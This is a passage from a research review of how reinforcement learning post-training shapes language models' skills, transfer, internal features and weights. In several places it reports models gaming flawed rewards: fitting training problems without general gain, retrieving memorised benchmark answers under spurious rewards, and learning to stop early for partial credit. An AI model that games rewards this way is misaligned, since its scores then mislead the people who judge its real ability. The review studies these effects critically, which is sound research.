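The string-function experiment by Pang and Wang is closer to ordinary practice, because it applies GRPO, with groups of 16, to a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that reasons in words. The model was trained on 18 functions and tested on six others. In each training problem, it was given an output of four to six digits and had to find two inputs that produce it. The harder tests involved more answers, longer outputs or both, or used functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length.

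Another language model sorted the responses into derivation, which works out most digits from the function's rules, and enumeration, which guesses whole strings and checks them. It agreed with hand labels on 96 of 100 responses. On unseen functions of the trained type, 85% of responses used derivation, but fewer than 50% did on the three hardest tests. In most failures, the tested model kept guessing in a loop until it ran out of tokens. The score stayed above 80% when the only change was a request for more answers, but fell to 6% when input and output lengths differed.

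The reward was correct and the model usually used the right method in training, so neither a faulty reward nor a missing skill explains why the model stopped using that method.

When Pang and Wang replaced half the training problems with functions that have exactly one valid input, the share of responses using derivation on the hardest test rose from 48% to 92%. The score rose only from 6% to 25%, so the new mix largely fixed the choice of method but not its execution. Two more pairs of runs gave similar results. Execution must still have improved somewhat. Even if all of the first model's score came from derivation, its derivation responses scored only about 12% on average, and using derivation 92% of the time at that rate would give a score of about 11%.

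Adding variety with another 18 functions of the original kind, enough to match the number in the mixed set, did not improve the results. The single-answer problems weren't clearly harder either, and they looked less like the tests, which asked for several answers.

Pang and Wang explain the benefit by how RL assigns credit to each step. They prove that, with a pass-or-fail reward, a token's expected advantage equals how much it changes the probability of eventual success. A derivation step can rule out many candidates at once, while a failed guess rules out one. The difference is largest when only one answer is correct, since a random guess at a six-digit string then has a one-in-a-million chance of success.

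If this explanation is right, other ways of making guesses less useful should also encourage derivation. Pang and Wang cut the response limit from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 and, separately, forbade certain digits. Both changes raised the share of derivation. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, however, a tight token limit led to short answers with little working. A limit seems to favour whichever method fits within it, whether or not that method transfers.

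However, the proof concerns training problems and doesn't explain why the model guesses on new functions instead of using a method that RL rewarded in training. More derivation also doesn't always improve accuracy. With three single-answer problems for every ordinary one, the model used derivation most often but was less accurate than with an equal mix. In a sample of 128 difficult problems, execution errors rose from 24% to 33%.

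It is also unclear how common this failure is. Pang and Wang chose their base model because the task was at the edge of its ability. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 27% on the ordinary problems after RL, while Qwen3-4B reached 98% within 20 steps. The failure may be most visible for models between these extremes.

They also tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks. The average score was 35.1% before RL, 35.9% after the original training and 39.8% after the mixed training. Nearly all of the gain from mixed training came from three small tests, on which the mixed model solved about nine more problems than the base model, so the result is weak evidence that practice with string functions helps with mathematics.

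### Whether RL can combine skills

If a base model lacks a necessary skill, better rewards and longer training may not help. Researchers test this by teaching a model two skills separately, withholding examples that combine them, and then applying RL to problems that need both.

According to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), the models in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first learned individual functions such as f and g. RL then taught them to compute f(g(x)), a combination they had not seen. The ability also transferred to new settings. This counts against the idea that RL can only repeat complete solutions the base model already produces. But Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe point out in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) that the models had been through ordinary pretraining. RL may have strengthened an existing general ability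 to combine operations.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about invented people to separate the skill of recalling facts learned in training from the skill of using facts given in the prompt. Some questions need both skills. For example, the prompt may name a newspaper's new editor, and the model must then recall the occupation of that editor's business partner.

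They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by SFT and tested it on the combined questions. After learning the two skills separately, it correctly answered 35% of questions of a familiar form and 24% of those involving a relation absent from its training questions. After SFT on combined questions, it correctly answered 90% of the familiar questions but only 18% of those with an absent relation. Another table in the paper gives 8% instead of 18% for what appears to be the same test, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but both figures are below 24%.

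RL on 12,800 combined questions nearly doubled the accuracy of the model with both skills. Models that had learned only one of the skills improved much less. Models that had practised a small number of combined questions also improved much less, even though they started at about the same accuracy as the model with both skills. This may be because a model that has memorised certain forms of question answers those reliably and the rest almost never, which leaves few groups of answers with both successes and failures.

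The experiment by Cheng, Yin and colleagues shows that learning the component skills first makes RL much more useful. They conclude that RL creates new skills only when the model has mastered the components, citing the two-skill model's lead over its earlier version, which persisted at 512 attempts per question. But the earlier version could already answer between a quarter and a third of the combined questions, so it was already combining the skills, and the experiment does not show that RL created that ability.

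Qu began RL with three small models that almost never solved the test problems. Each problem required two to four operations in sequence on a five-digit string, including both F, which moves the first digit to the end, and G, which adds three to the first digit. The models had received different supervised training, and each then received the same 150 updates of GRPO. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded before and after RL.

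| Supervised training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

In the third row, every model performed F and G perfectly on their own, but two of the three gained nothing from RL, so mastering the components was not enough. Gemma may have improved because it could already solve a few of the training problems. Qu's logs show that before RL, it had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, that is about one success in 21,000 attempts, a rate that a test on 150 other problems could easily miss.

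The second row is evidence against the claim that a model must master every component first. These models almost always failed to perform G alone, but they could sometimes use it within a sequence, and RL improved them substantially. A test of isolated skills can therefore miss an ability that a model has only within a sequence. In all three models, RL helped when some attempts succeeded completely and could be reinforced, whether or not the model had passed both skill tests.

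This fits the successful-group count well, but it doesn't refute the missing-skills account. A model that can't perform a necessary step won't produce complete successes, and a few hundred supervised examples may be the easiest remedy. The two accounts differ only on models that have the component skills and still fail. In Qu's experiments, those failures seem to come from too few successes. But the runs were short, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that most of their failed runs succeeded with four to eight times the budget.

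### How the parts fit together

Some ways of combining skills transfer better than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this with Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target by doing arithmetic on given numbers. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles with three or four numbers. The models then solved 68–75% of five-number puzzles and 41–45% of six-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts. These averages exclude unstable runs, so they show what successful training can do rather than what a typical run would.

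Larger puzzles may only require more of the same steps, so Park and colleagues tested new combinations at a fixed size. They removed from training every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, including its four-number extensions. The trained model still learned to use those patterns correctly. The base model could write such expressions, but very rarely wrote one that solved the puzzle it was given, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. RL seems to have taught the model when to use the pattern, which is a skill in itself even if the individual operations were familiar.

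Some patterns remained harder than others of the same size. Expressions that split four numbers into two pairs were the easiest. The hardest put one number first and the complicated part last, as in A/(B − C/D). A model that writes from left to right has to produce "A/" before it has computed the divisor.

When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote an expression of that hardest shape with division, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 77% when the complicated part came first. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 80% and 83%. The gap therefore shrinks with model size and may be minor in the largest models.

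The researchers gave each pattern about the same number of training puzzles. Standard Countdown puzzle generators produce far more addition and subtraction than other operations, so a model can get a high average score while failing on rarer structures. Poor transfer to a new kind of problem may sometimes reflect a weakness that the average training score hid.

### Imitating successes or comparing them with failures

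Rejection fine-tuning collects a model's correct solutions and trains the model to imitate them. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared it with GRPO in a world where they could check every step.

One study pretrained a small transformer on an artificial grammar in which symbols expand into strings and strings contract back into symbols. The model then had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. In the harder problems, the ordinary step-by-step solution didn't fit within that limit, so the model needed shortcuts that combined several steps. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", the model can validly replace "bae" with "a" in one step. The reward depended on the format and the final symbol, not on whether each step was valid.

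Imitation improved scores faster at first but then levelled off, and GRPO overtook it, particularly on the hardest problems. Valid shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered ordinary steps by about iteration 12,500, so a short experiment would have favoured imitation. Before RL, the model had solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. Both groups were harder than anything in RL training, so the shortcuts transferred to longer problems.

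Imitation didn't fail for lack of exploration. The imitating model tried many shortcuts, but most of them were invalid. Suppose a GRPO group contains n successes and m failures, and a particular kind of step appears in a of the successes and b of the failures. The update then pushes that step in proportion to

a/n − b/m

If an invalid shortcut appears in one of four successes and three of four failures, the difference between the two rates is −0.5, and GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Imitation discards the failures and copies the successes, including the one that contains the shortcut. Penalising failures may therefore help partly by removing bad steps that occasionally accompany a correct answer. GRPO can do this without a process reward, provided the bad steps appear more often in failures than in successes.

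Pretraining data also mattered. When it often contained consecutive contractions, the model later learned during RL to compress them into shortcuts. A control model that saw about as many contractions, but fewer in a row, learned far fewer shortcuts. Knowing the individual steps was again not enough; the model also needed experience of carrying them out in sequence.

The paper argues that RL built new procedures instead of reweighting complete solutions already in the base model. That fairly describes what changed in practice, although the base model's success rate may have been tiny rather than zero, as with BoxNet. Much of the difficulty also came from the token limit, because the harder problems needed only one or a few more ordinary steps than would fit. RL therefore taught the model to shorten a procedure whose steps it already knew.

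### Attempts to repeat the results in larger models

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main part of their experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits within a token limit. They gave the logic gates unfamiliar names and used SFT to teach the model to remove one gate at a time. After SFT, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 57 of 160 longer circuits within 16 attempts, and every solution used at least one valid shortcut.

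In seven of the nine circuits where it applied, the trained model also correctly used a shortcut that RL had never required, replacing "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X. This is good evidence that the model had learned more than a list of replacements, but weaker evidence that it had gained a new ability. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data almost certainly included Boolean algebra, and the model may have recognised the renamed gates from how they behaved.

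Allchin trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a task about divisibility by seven, in which it chose symbols without writing out any reasoning. Over 300 iterations of PPO, five of six runs climbed close to the best possible score, but four of them then fell below random play and the fifth dropped back to its earlier plateau. In two collapsed models, a classifier could still read the hidden state, so the models still had the information they needed but had stopped using it.

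Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could not run their RL experiment on OLMo-3-7B, because even its final, instruction-tuned version won only 60% of ordinary games and lost mostly by giving invalid commands. They tested single decisions instead and found that the model was slower to give up on a tool it strongly associated with an obstacle. It switched after one failure 74% of the time for the strongest associations and 95% for the weakest. The prior habits in their small world therefore have a counterpart in a real language model, but nobody has yet tested whether counting successful groups predicts what a language model will learn from RL.

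## Evidence from weights, internal features and written reasoning

Two of Allchin's collapsed models still tracked the hidden state but no longer used it to earn reward, which their scores alone could not have shown. Researchers have looked for similar evidence in ordinary language models by examining their internal activity, the changes RL makes to their weights and the reasoning they write. Much of this evidence is correlational, and a feature can grow stronger during training without causing the gain in accuracy. Some studies also change a feature, a weight or the reward and measure the effect on the score.

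### Features that RL strengthens

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret because each number helps represent many things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and researchers interpret it by looking at the text where it is most active. The method assumes that networks represent concepts as roughly linear directions and pack many of them into a limited number of dimensions (*Delta-Crosscoder*, 2026).

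Separately trained dictionaries number their features arbitrarily, so it is hard to follow one feature through training. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided this by training a single dictionary of 12,288 features on a base model and all its RL checkpoints together. They followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics. Only about ten features changed much, mostly in the last layers, and 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. The features that strengthened were active on arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas, while those that weakened were active on the objects and units in the problem.

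Du and colleagues graded each answer in two ways. Strict accuracy counts only correct answers inside the expected tags, as the reward did, while lenient accuracy counts correct answers in any form. They then added the strengthened features to the base model's activations, without any RL.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Responses with the right tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
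| Base model with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the features reproduced the whole gain in strict accuracy, but adding random directions did not. This is good causal evidence that the short run mostly taught formatting. The confidence intervals imply a test of about 120 problems, so RL's gain in lenient accuracy amounts to four problems. Formatting also accounted for most of the transfer between two sets of mathematics problems, since a model trained on GSM8K gained 13 points in strict accuracy on MATH-500 but only three in lenient accuracy.

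Progress had levelled off because the learning rate was scheduled to shrink, and it resumed when Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant rate. They report that lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408, which they call a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. This is weak evidence that some runs stop too early. The gain is 13 more correct answers on 120 problems, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the two scores came from independent samples. The 0.300 also seems to be the base model's score, judging by the strict score and tag rate, so the gain probably includes the first 600 steps of training.

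In a separate test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the trained model solved 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong on its single most likely answer. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. This fits the sharpening account, but the base model already solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts on average. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks like the Manufactoria puzzles, where 12,800 attempts produced no success.

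Putting worked examples in a base model's prompt is another way to check how much of RL's gain was already available. On GSM8K, the examples raised the model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, which is nearly all of the gain from RL, which reached 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, about a third of the gain from RL, which reached 61.4%.

Du and colleagues also identified features that matter for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model cut lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, but barely affected scores on tests of general knowledge and logic. Adding them to the base model recovered only about six of the 34 points that RL had gained in that comparison. Arithmetic evidently depends on these features, but strengthening them is not enough to reproduce most of RL's gain. Their narrow effect suggests one reason why practice at calculation might do little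 for other subjects.

All of these interventions used 1.5-billion-parameter models, and the removal tests were inconclusive at 3 and 7 billion parameters. The dictionary also leaves about half the variation in activations unexplained, so RL could have changed something in the unexplained half. The main measurements come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning.

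### Shared features and multiple-choice tests

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained models by RL and by SFT on the same mathematics data. They compared the models using crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for several models and let each feature contribute differently to each model. SFT produced many features that belonged almost entirely to the trained model. RL produced few such features and mostly changed the strength of features shared with the base model. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that a common training penalty, of the kind Shi and colleagues used, can make shared features look specific to one model. Because the penalty applied to both methods, the contrast between RL and SFT is more reliable than the number of new features.

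They then looked for features behind the transfer from mathematics to five tests of general and scientific knowledge. Using only questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, they found 16 such features in Qwen2.5-7B and 50 in Qwen3-4B. Switching these features off made the RL models get 14–46% of the questions wrong, and amplifying them made the base models get 12.5–56% right.

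The choice of questions exaggerates both effects. The RL model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance can only lower the first score and raise the second. On a question with four options, a random change of answer would be right about a quarter of the time. Some answers may also have changed by chance, because Qwen2.5-7B's overall score on CommonsenseQA fell slightly after RL. Guessing alone can't explain the largest gains, so the features probably matter. But Qwen3-4B began at 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about what guessing among five options would give, and its rise to 50.5% could come mostly from learning to give a readable answer. The experiment therefore fits both the recovery of unused knowledge and faulty measurement.

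### One direction in the weights

Researchers can also examine what RL does to the weights themselves. A layer's weights form a matrix W, and training changes it by ΔW. Any such change can be written as a sum of simple components:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The first component measures how closely the layer's input matches the pattern v₁ and adds a proportional amount of the pattern u₁ to the output. The number σ₁ sets the component's strength, and the components are ordered from strongest to weakest. A change is low-rank if a few components account for nearly all of it.

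*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the leading component of the weight change carried over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, tested whether the other components helped. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown puzzles and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO, and every ten steps they replaced the accumulated weight change with its leading component and continued from there. In both cases, ordinary GRPO earned a clearly higher training reward but did only slightly better on the test.

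Ye and colleagues call this "implicit reward overfitting". They interpret the discarded components as having raised the reward by fitting the training problems, without adding general ability. If so, part of the rise in reward during an ordinary run is over-optimisation, and a researcher who waited for the reward to level off would stop training too late.

The experiment doesn't establish this. Ordinary GRPO still did at least as well on the test, so the extra reward may have brought no benefit, but it did no visible harm. Replacing the weights every ten steps also disrupts the model, which could itself lower the reward in the following steps. If a run uses a problem only once, the model has no chance to memorise it before being scored, so any gap between training reward and test accuracy on such problems would have to come from differences in sampling or grading. Scoring both models on old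 and new problems under identical settings would settle the question.

Both tests used the same kind of problem as training, so they can't show whether gaining the extra reward reduced transfer. Ye and colleagues suggest that overfitting explains why trained models do worse than their base models at large k, but these runs measured only ordinary accuracy.

In a second experiment, which did include other domains, Ye and colleagues took four RL-trained models and kept only the leading component of each model's total change. Across four tests of instruction following, knowledge and safety, 15 of the 16 scores fell, by 2.6 to 7.2 points. They conclude that the other components preserve the model's general abilities.

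The base model has none of these components and still has its general abilities, so that explanation can't be quite right. The other components may instead offset damage done by the leading one. The leading component has little effect at its natural size, so the researchers enlarged it until it was as big as the original change, and the enlargement may have caused the damage. Either way, a part of the update that looks redundant on the training task can matter on other tasks.

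If the leading component of a low-rank change keeps growing in the same direction, a longer run mostly extends the same shift. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) uses this idea to predict later weights by fitting a straight line to early ones. It also cites a proposed link between low rank and the preference for small changes described in *RL's Razor*. However, *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) reports that many weights in four models did not change linearly, so a straight line misses some of what happens later in training. A researcher therefore can't tell in advance from the direction of the weights that a longer run would add nothing new.

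### Where memorised answers come from

Low-rank weight changes don't show whether the ability that RL brings out is reasoning or memory. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* examines whether it is memory in Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on spurious rewards. During training, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to the model, while the full text became less predictable. For Llama and OLMo models, both became less predictable. We would expect this pattern if Qwen had memorised the answers, but it is only a correlation.

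The researchers then looked for the layers responsible. They counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards. Restoring the original weights in part of layers 18–20 lowered accuracy on leaked problems from 98% to 86% in MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% in Minerva. On LiveMathBench, which they treat as free of leaks, accuracy stayed at 70%. They conclude that these layers trigger retrieval of stored answers and that later layers adapt to the signal.

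The contrast with LiveMathBench supports this, but the definition of "leaked" is a problem. The leaked problems were chosen because the base model got them wrong, yet it scored 78% on the MATH-500 set when tested again, so it could already solve most of them some of the time. RL raised the score by 20 points, and restoring the layers removed 12 of those points. The layers were also not enough by themselves. When only layers 18–22 kept their trained weights, the model scored 46% on the Minerva set, below the base model's 50%.

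A more selective intervention had a smaller effect. The researchers trained a detector for leaked problems and weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 whenever it was triggered. On MATH-500, this removed 19 of 128 successes, but most of the successes where the detector was triggered remained. Scores on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench did not change because the detector was never triggered there.

The interventions make it more credible that memory explains part of the gains from spurious rewards on MATH-500, but they don't rule out the other explanations in that dispute. They are consistent with faulty measurement, because a leaked test overstates ability, and also with a poor reward, because random or wrong scores can strengthen retrieval from memory. They don't show how much of the gain from correct rewards also comes from stronger retrieval.

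### From puzzles to mathematics

Written reasoning is easier to inspect than activations, and it can show which methods a model carries into a new domain. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model only on logic puzzles, then tested it on mathematics. They first trained it to imitate a stronger model's puzzle solutions, because it could solve almost none itself. They then trained it with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that works with the probability of a whole response.

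The researchers used a classifier to label each passage of reasoning as, for example, calculating, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking. The table gives results on the 100 problems of OlymMATH-Hard, with 32 attempts at each.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Hypotheses per response | Backtracks per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5% | 16% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| SFT on puzzles | 2.7% | 23% | 2.02 | 0.41 |
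| SFT, then ordinary RL | 2.8% | 29% | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| SFT, then RL with a novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36% | 1.20 | 0.41 |

Ordinary RL cut hypotheses by about 70% and backtracking by 80%, while calculation and checking became more common. On the training puzzles, the two exploratory moves, hypotheses and backtracking, almost disappeared within 20 steps. The model had probably learned which approach suited these puzzles, so trying others rarely brought any reward.

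Coverage of hard mathematics rose by six points even though exploratory writing declined, so a decline in such writing does not necessarily mean a loss of ability. The same caution applies to Cheng and colleagues' finding of fewer routes per question after RL. Most of the transfer on easier mathematics came from imitation. On AIME 2025, SFT on puzzles raised pass@1 from 9.4% to 27.0%, and ordinary RL added only 2.6 points.

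The intervention is the novelty bonus, which gives extra reward to correct responses containing steps that were unlikely under the SFT model. The two RL runs shared a starting model, puzzles and optimiser, so the seven-point difference in pass@32 should come from the bonus or from chance. The bonus run solved 16 problems that the ordinary run missed, and the ordinary run solved nine that the bonus run missed. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time, so chance is a serious possibility. Maniparambil and colleagues also picked the bonus checkpoint for its mathematics score, which biases the comparison in its favour.

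The evidence that hypotheses and backtracking caused the difference is even weaker. On those 16 problems, the bonus model succeeded in 24 of 512 attempts, and only three of those successes contained the combination of moves the researchers were looking for. That combination was more common among successes than failures, but it cannot explain the other 21 successes.

The benefit, if real, could arise because the ordinary reward gave no credit for variety or because the policy gradient favoured whatever already worked most often. The bonus changes the reward and also counteracts this effect of the policy gradient, so the result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

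### Old skills in terminal agents

In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied models that complete software tasks by typing commands. They propose that pretraining and SFT supply individual skills, such as searching files or running tests, while RL teaches the model when to use them. They had GPT-5.4 label which of 60 skills an 8-billion-parameter model used on 589 tasks, before and after RL.

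Skills that occurred together before RL mostly still did afterwards (correlation 0.83). The similarity between tasks, measured by the skills used on each, changed much more (correlation 0.27). Yao and colleagues infer that RL kept the same skills but reorganised their use.

This fits the idea that RL recombines what a model already has, but neither number is strong evidence for it. Some skills, such as editing a program and then testing it, probably occur together because the work requires both, whatever the model has learned. The low figure may partly be noise, because each task has only 60 yes-or-no labels from one attempt, while each skill has 589. Running the untrained model twice would show how much the pattern varies without RL.

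Yao and colleagues also found that general habits predicted success better than the list of skills did. The two best predictors were checking the result before finishing and avoiding repeated commands. They tested both by changing the reward. Penalising repetition improved scores, but rewarding checks made the model check more often without improving its scores. Checking therefore predicted success without causing it, and the same could be true of backtracking in the mathematics study.

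In another intervention, Yao and colleagues filtered a public collection of environments to improve verifier quality. They judged that over 60% of the environments had faults such as weak tests. They then trained models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on the filtered set, which was less than 30% the size of the original. Compared with published results for the full collection, the average gain from RL was 106% larger on one outside benchmark and 30% larger on another. This is some of the most direct evidence that a cleaner reward improves transfer. But the filter also removed tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice, so easier training tasks may have contributed.

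The effect of a flawed reward also depended on the starting model. In runs that gave partial credit on unfiltered tasks, a model with narrow SFT got better at the training tasks but worse on outside benchmarks, apparently because it learned to stop early. A model with broader SFT improved on both under the same reward. Although the broader SFT dataset was also larger, the result suggests that a model is less likely to rely on a shortcut if it has the skills to do the task properly.

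Finally, the researchers trained the model on only two of eight kinds of task, debugging and system administration. On about 300 new tasks, the average success rate rose from 32.3% to 49.2%, compared with 53.9% after training on all eight. The success rate on each of the six untrained kinds rose by 11 to 25 percentage points. All eight kinds use the same command line and come from the same collection, so much of what the model learned from one kind would have been useful in the others.
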